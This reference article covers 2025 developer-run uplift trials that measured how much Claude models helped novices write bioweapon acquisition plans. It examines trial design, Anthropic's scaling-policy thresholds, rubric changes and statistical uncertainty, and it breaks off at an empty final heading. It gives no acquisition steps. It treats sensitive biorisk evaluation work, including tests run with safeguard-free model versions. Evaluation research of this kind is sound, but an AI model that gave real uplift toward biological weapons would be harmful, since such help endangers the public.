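# Developer-run trials of AI help with planning bioweapons acquisition, 2025

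## What an acquisition uplift trial measures

An acquisition uplift trial is a controlled experiment that estimates how much an AI model would help a person plan to acquire a biological weapon. Two groups of people are assigned to write an end-to-end acquisition plan, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and an AI model. Biodefense specialists then mark the plans, and the difference between the groups' average marks measures "uplift", the improvement in people's performance on a task when they have a model's help. Participants only write plans and do not obtain or make anything.

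Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ran several of these trials in 2025 and published scores from them in its system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The scores mattered because Anthropic had committed to stronger safeguards for any model that could give a would-be attacker significant help. Few other companies ran such trials and published the scores. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies, lists one trial at Anthropic and none at the other six.

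### Why test people

Quizzes are much cheaper than uplift trials, but it is hard to turn their results into a statement about risk. Developers do run them, and models do well. Within a year, Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it on a test of virology troubleshooting from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. But somebody planning an attack has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and fit the answers together, and a quiz tests none of these skills. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) therefore argues that a more useful test should put real people in something close to the feared situation and compare the model with the easiest alternative, which is the internet.

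OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) already included both conditions. A fixed set of questions may understate how much a model can help, because a person can reword a question, catch a mistake or follow up. Several groups had by then shown that chatbots would produce hazardous information, but not whether a search engine would have found the same information. OpenAI had some reason to take that possibility seriously, because its researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected.

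### Two studies from January 2024

The first published comparison of this kind came from RAND, an American policy research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans on a 9-point scale. The final score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational marks, so a very low mark on one kept the score low even if the other was high. Internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and teams with a chatbot 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about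 64% of the time. But with only four internet-only plans and eight chatbot plans, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and one of the chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching. Team composition seems to have mattered more than either chatbot. Three extra teams with different backgrounds, all with a chatbot, produced both the lowest score in the study (1.25) and the highest (5.24, after a shortened grading). Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, because the teams had only written plans, RAND overstated its result when it concluded that language models do not raise the risk of an attack.

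OpenAI published its study days later, on January 31. It was larger and much shorter, with 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and half of them students, in sessions of up to five hours. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everybody completed five separate tasks rather than one long plan, and each task covered a different agent and process so that no participant would learn a whole pathway. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so their larger gain could reflect either their expertise or their access to that version. OpenAI also doubted that significance was the right test, because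 the usual statistics guard against false alarms, and here missing a real danger could do far more harm. Both studies tested models from 2023. Anthropic presented its 2025 trials as an update to RAND's finding, and by the end of that year Brent and McKelvey (2025), both at RAND, were arguing the opposite of the 2024 conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

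### How a trial runs

Anthropic's trials followed a common design, which the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (February 2025) describes in some detail. Participants are not weapons experts, because the concern is how much a model helps such people. Anthropic used its own employees in one early round and otherwise hired through firms that supply contractors for AI work. The groups are small, and the Future of Life Institute reports 8 to 10 people per group for the May 2025 trial.

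The control group has only basic internet resources, while the model-assisted group has the same resources plus Claude. Because both groups can search the web, the comparison isolates what the model adds. RAND and OpenAI both assigned participants at random. Anthropic's description of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials gives no method of assignment, which matters because one unusually able person can greatly shift the average in groups this small.

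The assisted group uses a helpful-only version of Claude, which has its harmlessness safeguards removed, rather than the public version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) requires this because an attacker might get past a model's refusals or steal the model. RAND's experience shows that refusals otherwise affect the measurement, so a poor result might mean that the model lacks relevant knowledge or only that it refused to answer. The score therefore measures the model's underlying ability. Ordinary users of the released product would encounter refusals and filters, and would presumably get less help.

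Participants in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials had 12 hours across two days, whereas the attacker described in Anthropic's policy has up to a year. The short limit probably overstates the model's benefit somewhat, since people with only a search engine might catch up if they had months. It could also understate the benefit if people need more than two days to learn to use a model well. Participants could use any software they liked, but Anthropic did not coach them in using it, whereas OpenAI had trained its participants in getting good answers from a model.

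Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte score the finished plans with a rubric, a fixed marking scheme that awards credit for the key steps of the acquisition pathway. The score is the percentage of available marks a plan earns, not its chance of working. Scores can depend a good deal on how the rubric treats early mistakes. OpenAI's rubric gave no credit for the later steps of a category once a participant had missed a preliminary one, on the grounds that the later steps could no longer succeed.

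The graders also count critical failures, errors that would each make the plan fail in reality, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one. In 2025, Anthropic published raw scores and critical failures in side-by-side charts.

What usually reaches the headlines is a single number, and it comes from a division. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has four people. The control plans score 15%, 20%, 20% and 25%, an average of 20%. The assisted plans score 35%, 40%, 55% and 70%, an average of 50%. The uplift multiple is the assisted group's average score divided by the control group's average:

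50 ÷ 20 = 2.5

The difference is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. Now replace one of the control participants who scored 20% with somebody who scores 60%. The control average rises to 30%, the multiple drops to about 1.7 and the difference to 20 points, and all this with exactly the same model. The multiple has a ceiling too. With a control average of 20% it can never exceed 5, because no plan can score above 100%. And neither figure registers critical failures: if the 70% plan contains one, it would fail as written, yet it pulls both numbers up. (RAND's averages from 2024, put through the same division, give a multiple of 0.94, a slight loss.)

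These trials are text-based and include no laboratory work. Anthropic calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, which also depend on access to materials and equipment, persistence, and tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory know-how that is hard to put into words. It is unsettled how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. In a 2024 pilot, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. With so few people and such easy protocols, the pilot is only weak evidence that a lack of bench skills may hold novices back less than many experts suppose.

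### The policy behind the trials

Anthropic ran the trials to answer a question it faced under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, which dates from 2023, is a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The version in force at the start of 2025, which took effect in October 2024, ties capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and the ASLs are successively stricter sets of safeguards. Each ASL covers both deployment (how hard the model is to misuse) and security (how hard it is to steal).

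At the start of 2025, every Anthropic model was at ASL-2, which required, among other things, training the model to refuse harmful requests and keeping security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires defenses that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and strong protection against theft by criminals, terrorist groups and other attackers short of the most capable states. A model needs ASL-3 once it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic did not define "significantly" with a number. It admitted in a footnote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities instead.

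Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, took effect on March 31. It named this threshold CBRN-3 and added a higher one, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, but had not yet published what those were. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes version 3.0, released in February 2026.

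Anthropic's 2024 policy judges whether help is significant by comparing what potential attackers could do with full access to a model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise to begin with. The date is fixed because, if each model were compared only with whatever was already available, a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in risk without any single model looking responsible. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. One difficulty is that a control group in 2025 searches the internet of 2025. If that internet is more helpful than the one of 2023, perhaps because AI-written answers now appear in ordinary searches, the trial will understate uplift as the policy defines it. OpenAI dealt with part of this problem in its own study by disqualifying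 any control participant who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines.

Under the policy, Anthropic must also make the case that a new model is far enough below the threshold. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case succeeds. If it fails, Anthropic has to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, even if nobody has shown that it did. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could not make this case.

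A low score on a rule-out evaluation shows that a model lacks a capability, but a high score doesn't show that the model has it. For example, a model that fails basic questions about laboratory work won't be able to guide anybody through acquiring a weapon, but one that passes might not be able to either. A rule-in evaluation is hard and realistic enough for a high score to count as evidence that the model has the capability. Anthropic used one long virology task, which the model carries out without a human partner, for both purposes. A score below 50% counted toward ruling out the need for ASL-3, and a score above 80% counted toward ruling it in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, which counted toward neither conclusion.

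Quizzes quickly stop being useful for ruling out dangerous capability. Experts average 22.1% on SecureBio's virology test, and by May 2025 all the Claude models in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above that, so the test could no longer provide reassurance. On a set of 33 bioweapons questions from Deloitte, Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, below the threshold of 27, but Anthropic considered the hand grading unreliable. An uplift trial is harder to max out and is well suited to ruling out dangerous capability. If novices make decent use of an unsafeguarded model and still write bad plans, the model is unlikely to get them through an actual acquisition, which is much harder. Good plans are weaker evidence, because writing a plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. Anthropic nevertheless set numerical thresholds both for ruling dangerous capability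 out and for ruling it in, including an average score that it registered in advance as a sign of ASL-3 capability.

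## The Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials, February 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, with the same ASL-2 safeguards as its earlier models. It based its choice of safeguards partly on two uplift trials. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and the others came through Sepal AI, a contractor firm. Each person had 12 hours to draft a plan, and Deloitte graded the plans.

### What the participants scored

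Anthropic reported that the Sepal participants averaged 24% ± 9% without a model and 50% ± 21% with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The employees averaged 27% ± 9% without the model and 57% ± 20% with it. Average scores with the model were therefore 2.08 times as high for the Sepal participants (50 ÷ 24) and 2.11 times as high for the employees (57 ÷ 27). Anthropic gave a single figure of about 2.1.

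The two groups' ratios are close, which is a little surprising because people who work at an AI company have presumably had more practice with Claude than most contractors and might be expected to get more out of it. Their plans scored 7 points higher than the contractors' with the model, but also slightly higher without it, so most of the difference disappears when the score with the model is divided by the score without it.

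The spread of scores was about twice as wide with a model as without one, so some people probably gained far more than others. One employee scored 91%, but no participant in either trial produced a convincing plan without critical failures, so even that plan would not have worked.

Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saved at different points in its training, and ran the uplift trials on earlier snapshots rather than the released model. Instead of repeating the trials on the final model, it checked that the model's scores on automated tests fell within the range of the earlier snapshots' scores. The check was sensible but limited, because Anthropic could have missed a late improvement that shows up only when people use the model.

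Refusals may also have lowered some scores. According to the system card, the assisted groups used a model without safeguards. But according to a chart caption in Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 19, 2025), the Sepal participants used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only one of them labeled helpful-only. The employees used either another preview version or the production version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous model. If some of these versions still refused harmful requests, the scores understate what a model without safeguards could do.

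Some employees used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on the market, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well in the trials. The trials therefore showed that Claude helped people write better plans, but not that the new model helped more than the old one.

### Two sets of thresholds

Anthropic registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capability. It considered that scores below 50% suggested several key steps were wrong. Neither threshold takes the control group's scores into account. The assisted group's actual averages, 50% and 57%, were far below 80% but not below 50%, so the result was inconclusive on this measure, though nearer the reassuring end.

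Anthropic had a second pair of thresholds from its threat analysis, which suggested that a multiple of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The trials' multiple was about 2.1, and Anthropic cited the comparison with 2.8 when it reported the scores.

The system card does not explain how Anthropic arrived at either number. Anthropic considers some of its thresholds and results for CBRN weapons too sensitive to publish, although it shares its complete assessment with outside testers. The card also mentions a "probabilistic model" behind Anthropic's best estimates of how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, but does not describe the model. It labels only the 80% mark "pre-registered", so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic settled on 2.8 before or after it saw the scores.

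Anthropic derived both multiples for a "real-world" trial but adopted a similar threshold for its written trials to be conservative. The reasoning seems to be that somebody with a good plan still has to find equipment, do the lab work and keep going when things fail. If a model helps less with those tasks than with writing, a multiple of 2.8 on paper corresponds to a smaller one in practice, and the written trials would reach the threshold before a real-world trial did.

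But a difference in scoring has the opposite effect. Suppose a real-world trial counts only complete successes, and that 2% of people succeed without a model and 10% with one. The multiple is 5. In a written trial, the same unaided people might still earn a quarter of the marks for the easier parts, which they can find online. The assisted group would then need an average of 125% to show the same multiple. Partial credit raises the control group's average, which limits how large the multiple can be. A model could therefore stay under 2.8 in a written trial and exceed it in a real-world one, in which case the borrowed threshold would be lenient rather than conservative. It is hard to know which effect is larger without a real-world trial for comparison.

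### Why the multiple could not reach 5

The control averages from February show how tight the squeeze was:

| | Sepal participants | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Control average | 24% | 27% |
| Assisted average | 50% | 57% |
| Multiple | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Highest possible multiple | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Assisted average needed for 2.8× | 67% | 76% |
| Multiple at an assisted average of 80% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
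| Assisted average needed for 5× | 120% | 135% |

If no plan can score above 100%, the highest possible multiple of the 24% control average is about 4.2 (100 ÷ 24), which is less than 5.

Anthropic reused the thresholds in May with a control average of 25%, and Ho and Berg (2025) noticed the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI. They acknowledged that a multiple of 5 could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the rubric.

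In May, Anthropic also expressed the upper threshold in another form, as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. It did not define the term. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the gap between the two averages divided by the assisted average. The numbers fit. When the assisted average is 5 times the control average, the control average is one-fifth of it, and the gap is the other four-fifths, or 0.8. On this formula the Sepal result from February is

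(50 − 24) ÷ 50 = 0.52

and a full set of perfect plans would have given only 0.76. If Ho and Berg are right, the second form is the same threshold in different units and was just as far out of reach.

So no model, however capable, could have reached the 5× threshold in February. Of the published thresholds for these trials, only the 80% average could have indicated ASL-3 capability.

The 2.8× threshold was achievable, but the score needed to reach it depended on the control group's average. An assisted average of 70% would have exceeded the threshold among the Sepal participants (2.9×) but not among the employees (2.6×), even though the plans would have been equally good. With a control average above 36%, even flawless plans would have fallen below 2.8×, and the risk would have counted as acceptable. A fixed mark such as 80% avoids this problem, but it cannot separate the model's contribution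 from what people would have managed with a search engine.

The trials also leave some doubt about whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple is below 2.8. The system card does not define its ± figures or state the size of the groups. If the figures are standard deviations and each group had eight people, the rough 95% range for the multiple is 1.4 to 3.1 for the Sepal participants and 1.5 to 3.0 for the employees. Combining the two groups narrows the range to 1.6 to 2.7, which only just excludes 2.8. If the figures are standard errors, the range is much wider. However, Deloitte later updated its rubric, and Anthropic reported in May that the model's multiple was 1.53 under the new marking.

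### The decision to stay at ASL-2

Anthropic normally makes the case its policy requires by having its Frontier Red Team test a model and write a report. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, then criticizes the report. Because Anthropic found the early results for this model complicated, the two teams went through several rounds of revision and challenge. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

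SecureBio's virology test and the long virology task could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and Anthropic no longer trusted a public set of questions about laboratory skills to do so. Deloitte's bioweapons questions were more reassuring, since the model beat the experts on only about half of them. Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model for three days. They found it sometimes more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it still made errors that would have prevented success in practice.

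Anthropic's case therefore relied heavily on critical failures. Anthropic granted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps, made fewer mistakes on critical ones and helped people solve complex problems faster. But the model still made several critical errors over a whole task, and nobody in the trials had produced a convincing plan free of critical errors. Anthropic concluded that the total uplift was limited and that the model remained "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) described the failures more strongly, as "completely impeding success".

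This argument is reasonable for plans that people wrote in 12 hours. It is weaker for the attacker in Anthropic's policy, who has up to a year and might find and correct the mistakes. The policy also requires a margin. Anthropic had committed to showing that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold unless widely accessible techniques for getting more out of it, such as better prompting, advanced surprisingly fast. One reason was that somebody might steal the model in the months after testing and improve it. Trials in which participants had no coaching give little evidence of how large that margin was.

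The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related worry in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025). He suspected that the participants had too little scaffolding (software built around a model to help it with longer tasks) compared with what people would soon be able to use. He considered the result below the threshold "but not by all that much", and expected scores to keep rising, as they tend to on other tests.

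Anthropic was also cautious about the result. It kept ASL-2 but brought forward work on monitoring and on classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers for harmful content. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone would hardly have justified that warning, since the newer model had done no better in the uplift trials. But Anthropic had also seen improvement in every domain it tested and expected most leading models to run into similar difficulties soon. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Mowshowitz quoted, noted that OpenAI had given a similar warning about its own next models.

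Anthropic's March account was more cautious about the trials than the system card. Anthropic called them small and wrote that the groups with a model "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet, but didn't say by what multiple. It concluded that Claude could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps of acquiring a biological weapon. It also believed, partly because of this research, that its models were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold, and it was putting more money and effort into having the safeguards ready in time.

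Anthropic said in May that, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections in place before they became mandatory, and it expected to have to refine them once they were in use.

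## The Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trial, May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It had tested both in a new uplift trial, which it reported in the models' *System Card* (2025). People using Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group's. That multiple was higher than in February and slightly below 2.8, the highest at which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable.

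### Design

The trial had a control group and one group for each model, each with 8 to 10 people, so it probably involved between 24 and 30 participants. Anthropic hired them through Sepal AI, which had supplied some of February's participants, and Mercor, another firm that finds contractors for AI companies. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, and Deloitte again marked the plans. Anthropic says the scores for such long tasks measure how close, in biological terms, a participant came to a working solution.

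The assisted groups used Claude, with its safeguards removed, through the Claude.ai website. They could turn on extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before answering, and Research, a tool with which Claude runs many web searches and compiles the findings. The control group had to do its own searching, so some of the uplift could have come from faster and more thorough searches rather than from the model's own knowledge. The scores therefore measure the model and its software together. This matters little for estimating risk, since an attacker could use the same tools.

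Anthropic again gave participants no guidance on using the tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, drew on interviews with people who had run uplift studies. Many had seen participants use AI less than the researchers expected. Most thought that a study meant to find the most a model can do should train its participants or choose people who already know such tools. Contractors for AI companies may well know them, but Anthropic did not report how much experience its contractors had.

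The trial may also have understated the models' ability for another reason. On one of the long virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final versions of both models did better than the helpful-only versions it had tested. If the same was true in the uplift trial, the participants used slightly weaker models than the ones Anthropic released.

Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people to the groups at random. Two firms supplied the participants, so if one firm's contractors knew more biology and more of them ended up in the Opus 4 group, part of the gap in scores would come from recruitment. Anthropic calls the participants novices but does not give their education or explain how it screened them. It also does not describe any check that the control group avoided chatbots, which McCaslin and colleagues list as a common difficulty because anyone can open one after hours. If a few people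 in the control group used one, that would have raised the control average and lowered both multiples.

McCaslin and colleagues mention this trial as an example of a test that can provide valuable information, but provides less when outsiders cannot examine the method. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the rubric private, since a detailed marking scheme for acquisition plans might help someone write one. Disclosing how Anthropic divided up its participants seems less likely to help an attacker.

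### Scores and critical failures

| Group | Average score | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

(Dividing the rounded averages gives 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably used unrounded ones.)

All the participants' plans, including those made with Opus 4, had critical failures and would not have worked as written. In September, Anthropic added that people with access to the Claude 4 models had "substantially fewer" critical failures than the control group.

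In February, the spread of scores was about twice as wide with a model as without one, whereas in May it was similar in all three groups. Perhaps the benefit of Opus 4 depended less on who used it. But the participants and the rubric also changed, and either could explain the difference.

Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released version, so the 42% result is probably an underestimate. The underestimate would have to be large to matter, because with a control average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group would have needed 70% to reach a multiple of 2.8. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models separately, also found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic called the trial's results for Sonnet 4 initial and planned further testing, which it did not expect to change its conclusion.

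Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2025) in July and September 2025. The changelog in the later edition lists an added footnote, formatting fixes and corrected numbers for a coding test. The scores and multiples from the uplift trial are the same as in May, and the sentence about further testing of Sonnet 4 remains, without any new results.

### The regrading of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February, Anthropic had reported a multiple of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May it gave the figure as 1.53 and attributed the change to an updated rubric from Deloitte. Anthropic's wording is brief, but Deloitte seems to have marked the February plans again. If so, the new marking alone lowered the multiple by more than a quarter.

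Anthropic published the new multiple without the scores behind it, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. In February, the Sepal participants averaged 24% without a model and 50% with one. Their multiple would fall to 1.53 if the assisted average dropped to 37%, if the control average rose to 33%, or if both moved by less. May's control group averaged 25%, presumably under the new rubric, while February's control groups averaged 24% and 27% under the old one. This is weak evidence that Deloitte mainly became stricter with the assisted plans. Deloitte may have given too much credit under the old rubric to fluent passages that were wrong in the details, which a model can produce easily. If so, 1.53 is the better estimate, but nobody outside Anthropic and Deloitte can check.

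A new rubric can lower a multiple even if it adds the same number of points to both groups' scores. If Deloitte had given everybody ten more points for easy steps, the Sepal averages would have been 34% and 60%. The gap would still have been 26 points, but the multiple would have fallen from 2.1 to 1.8.

The regrading changes how the newer models look beside the older one:

| | Multiple published in February | Multiple under the updated rubric |
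|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | | 2.53 |

Under the same rubric, Sonnet 4 was slightly more helpful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though its multiple of 1.70 is lower than the 2.1 Anthropic published for the older model in February's card. Opus 4's multiple is about 20% higher than that published figure but 65% higher than the regraded one. Multiples from two reports are therefore comparable only if the graders used the same rubric for both, and readers would not have known about the rubric change if Anthropic hadn't mentioned it.

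The two trials used the same rubric but were not identical. Some of February's participants were Anthropic employees, and some may have used versions of Claude that still refused requests. Anthropic did not say whether the 1.53 covers the employees, the Sepal participants or both. The task may also have changed slightly. In its summary of the tests, Anthropic described the February plans as ways to "acquire" a biological weapon and the May plans as ways to "synthesize" one, although it called both trials acquisition trials.

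The threshold of 2.8 stayed where it was. Anthropic had derived it for real-world trials rather than from either rubric, so the new marking gave it no obvious reason to choose another number. But a rubric that produces lower multiples makes a fixed threshold harder to reach. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's multiple in the same proportion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the result would have been

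2.53 × (2.1 ÷ 1.53) ≈ 3.5

which is well above 2.8. This is a crude extrapolation, because the rubrics may differ most on just the kind of mistake that Opus 4 no longer makes. Still, the regrading moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple by almost 0.6, about twice the distance between Opus 4 and the threshold.

### The uncertainty in the 2.53

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3, and that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, whose result was close to the bar. It did not publish a margin of error for either multiple. The ranges that follow are this reference's own rough estimates, based on the averages, the ± figures and the group sizes. Anthropic did not define the ± figures in this card either.

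*The ratio of means method as an alternative to mean differences*, a simulation study of ways to combine medical trials, uses a convenient approximation for the ratio of two averages. It applies to the natural logarithm of the ratio, because on a logarithmic scale doubling and halving are changes of equal size. The variance of that logarithm is approximately

(1 ÷ n₁) × (SD₁ ÷ mean₁)² + (1 ÷ n₂) × (SD₂ ÷ mean₂)²

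where n is the number of people in a group and SD is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how far individuals typically fall from the average. Assume nine people per group, and assume that the ± figures are standard deviations. For Opus 4 and the control group this gives

(1 ÷ 9) × (13 ÷ 63)² + (1 ÷ 9) × (13 ÷ 25)² ≈ 0.0047 + 0.0300 ≈ 0.035

The square root, about 0.19, is the standard error of the logarithm. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and converting back from logarithms means dividing and multiplying 2.53 by about 1.44. The interval is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 and hardly changes with 8 or 10 people per group.

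The ± figures might instead be the half-widths of 95% intervals, so that "25% ± 13%" means that the true average probably lies between 12% and 38%. The uncertainty is then larger:

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported multiple | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| 95% interval if ± is a standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% interval if ± is a 95% half-width | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

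(The 4.4 is slightly above 4, the highest multiple possible with a control average of 25%, which shows how rough the approximation becomes with so few people.)

The ± figures are very unlikely to be standard errors. If they were, the control group's scores would have a standard deviation of about 39 points around an average of 25%. Scores between 0% and 100% can vary that much only if nearly all of them are close to one extreme or the other, for example if seven plans were worthless and two were almost perfect.

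Both intervals for Opus 4 contain the 2.8 threshold. If the model's true multiple were 2.8, a trial of this size would produce 2.53 or less about three times in ten, even if the narrower interval is correct. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat a result slightly below the threshold as proof that the model was below it. The conclusion about Sonnet 4 has better support. Its interval excludes 2.8 if the figures are standard deviations and only just includes it if they are half-widths, though neither interval accounts for the weaker snapshot.

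Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, who didn't use Claude. This group accounts for 0.0300 of the total of 0.035 in the calculation above, because a spread of 13 points is much larger relative to its average of 25% than to the Opus 4 group's average of 63%. If one of the nine control participants had scored about 23 points lower, the control average would have been 22.5% and Opus 4's multiple would have been 2.8. Anthropic could have narrowed the interval considerably by adding people to the control group, who need no access to an unreleased model.

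The trial gives much firmer evidence that Opus 4 helped at all. The 38-point gap between its users and the control group has a 95% interval of about 26 to 50 points if ± is a standard deviation, and 20 to 56 if it is a half-width. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for studies of this kind, recommends that new claims about AI's effects meet a stricter standard than the customary 5%. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed should arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. On an ordinary t-test, Opus 4's gain meets that standard under either reading of ±, and Sonnet 4's does not.

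The comparison between the two models is also more robust than the multiples because it does not involve the control group. Opus 4 users averaged 21 points more than Sonnet 4 users, with an interval of about 10 to 32 points, or 4 to 38 using half-widths. The older Sonnet 4 snapshot could explain part of that difference.

All these intervals assume that Anthropic assigned people to groups at random. They account only for chance in that assignment, not for the effect of the rubric.

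### The meaning of "raw uplift ≥ 0.8"

Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the 5× threshold but did not define the term. Under a formula that Ho and Berg suggested, 0.8 is equivalent to 5×. They thought the simple difference between the averages was a more natural definition, but with a control average of 25%, a difference of 0.8 would require an assisted average of 105%, so this threshold would also be out of reach.

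A simpler possibility is that the 0.8 comes from the 80% average that Anthropic had pre-registered for February's assisted groups. The description of the May trial does not include that figure. However, the caption to the May results uses "raw scores" for scores before any comparison with the control group, so "raw uplift" could be a loose name for the assisted group's average.

| Possible meaning of "raw uplift" | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Assisted average needed for 0.8 |
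|---|---|---|---|
| Gap divided by assisted average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 125% |
| Gap between the averages | 0.38 | 0.17 | 105% |
| Assisted average alone | 0.63 | 0.42 | 80% |

The wording counts somewhat against the last of these three meanings, since an average on its own isn't an uplift over anything. The two versions of the threshold would also require very different results, because an assisted average of 80% would be only 3.2 times the control average. But it is the only meaning under which a model could have reached the threshold.

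Neither model reached 0.8 under any definition, so the ambiguity did not affect the result in May, but it would matter for a stronger model. If 0.8 means an average of 80%, Opus 4 was 17 points short and a successor might well reach it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes February's card more broadly because Anthropic uses the word "uplift" without a methodological definition. A one-line formula would have resolved the ambiguity over 0.8 without revealing anything about biology.

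## How the trial fed the decision to protect Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic still released the model under ASL-3. Anthropic called this a "precautionary, provisional action" because it had not established that the model needed ASL-3. Its policy allowed it to apply ASL-3 when it could not rule out that need. It kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

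### Why 2.53 was not low enough

The figure of 2.8 comes from Anthropic's threat analysis. The company's policy sets no number and puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, shortly before Claude Opus 4's release, kept that rule. In a footnote, Anthropic warns that it may have to treat models as though they had crossed the threshold for a "substantial period", even if they are not demonstrably close to it.

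The policy also requires a margin below the threshold, and Opus 4 had little. The control group averaged 25%, so Opus 4's users would have reached a multiple of 2.8 by averaging 70% instead of 63%. Better prompting or chance could plausibly have added the missing 7 points, since the users had no coaching and the groups were small. Anthropic said only that the result was "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out ASL-3.

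The policy offered a way to keep such a model at ASL-2. If an assessment shows that a model is "just barely below the threshold", the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training until ASL-3 is ready. But Anthropic would first have had to be confident that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and the trial was too small to provide that confidence.

The trial could have reassured Anthropic, but it could not have shown that Opus 4 was above the threshold, because the result could not have reached a multiple of 5.

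### How much depended on the trial

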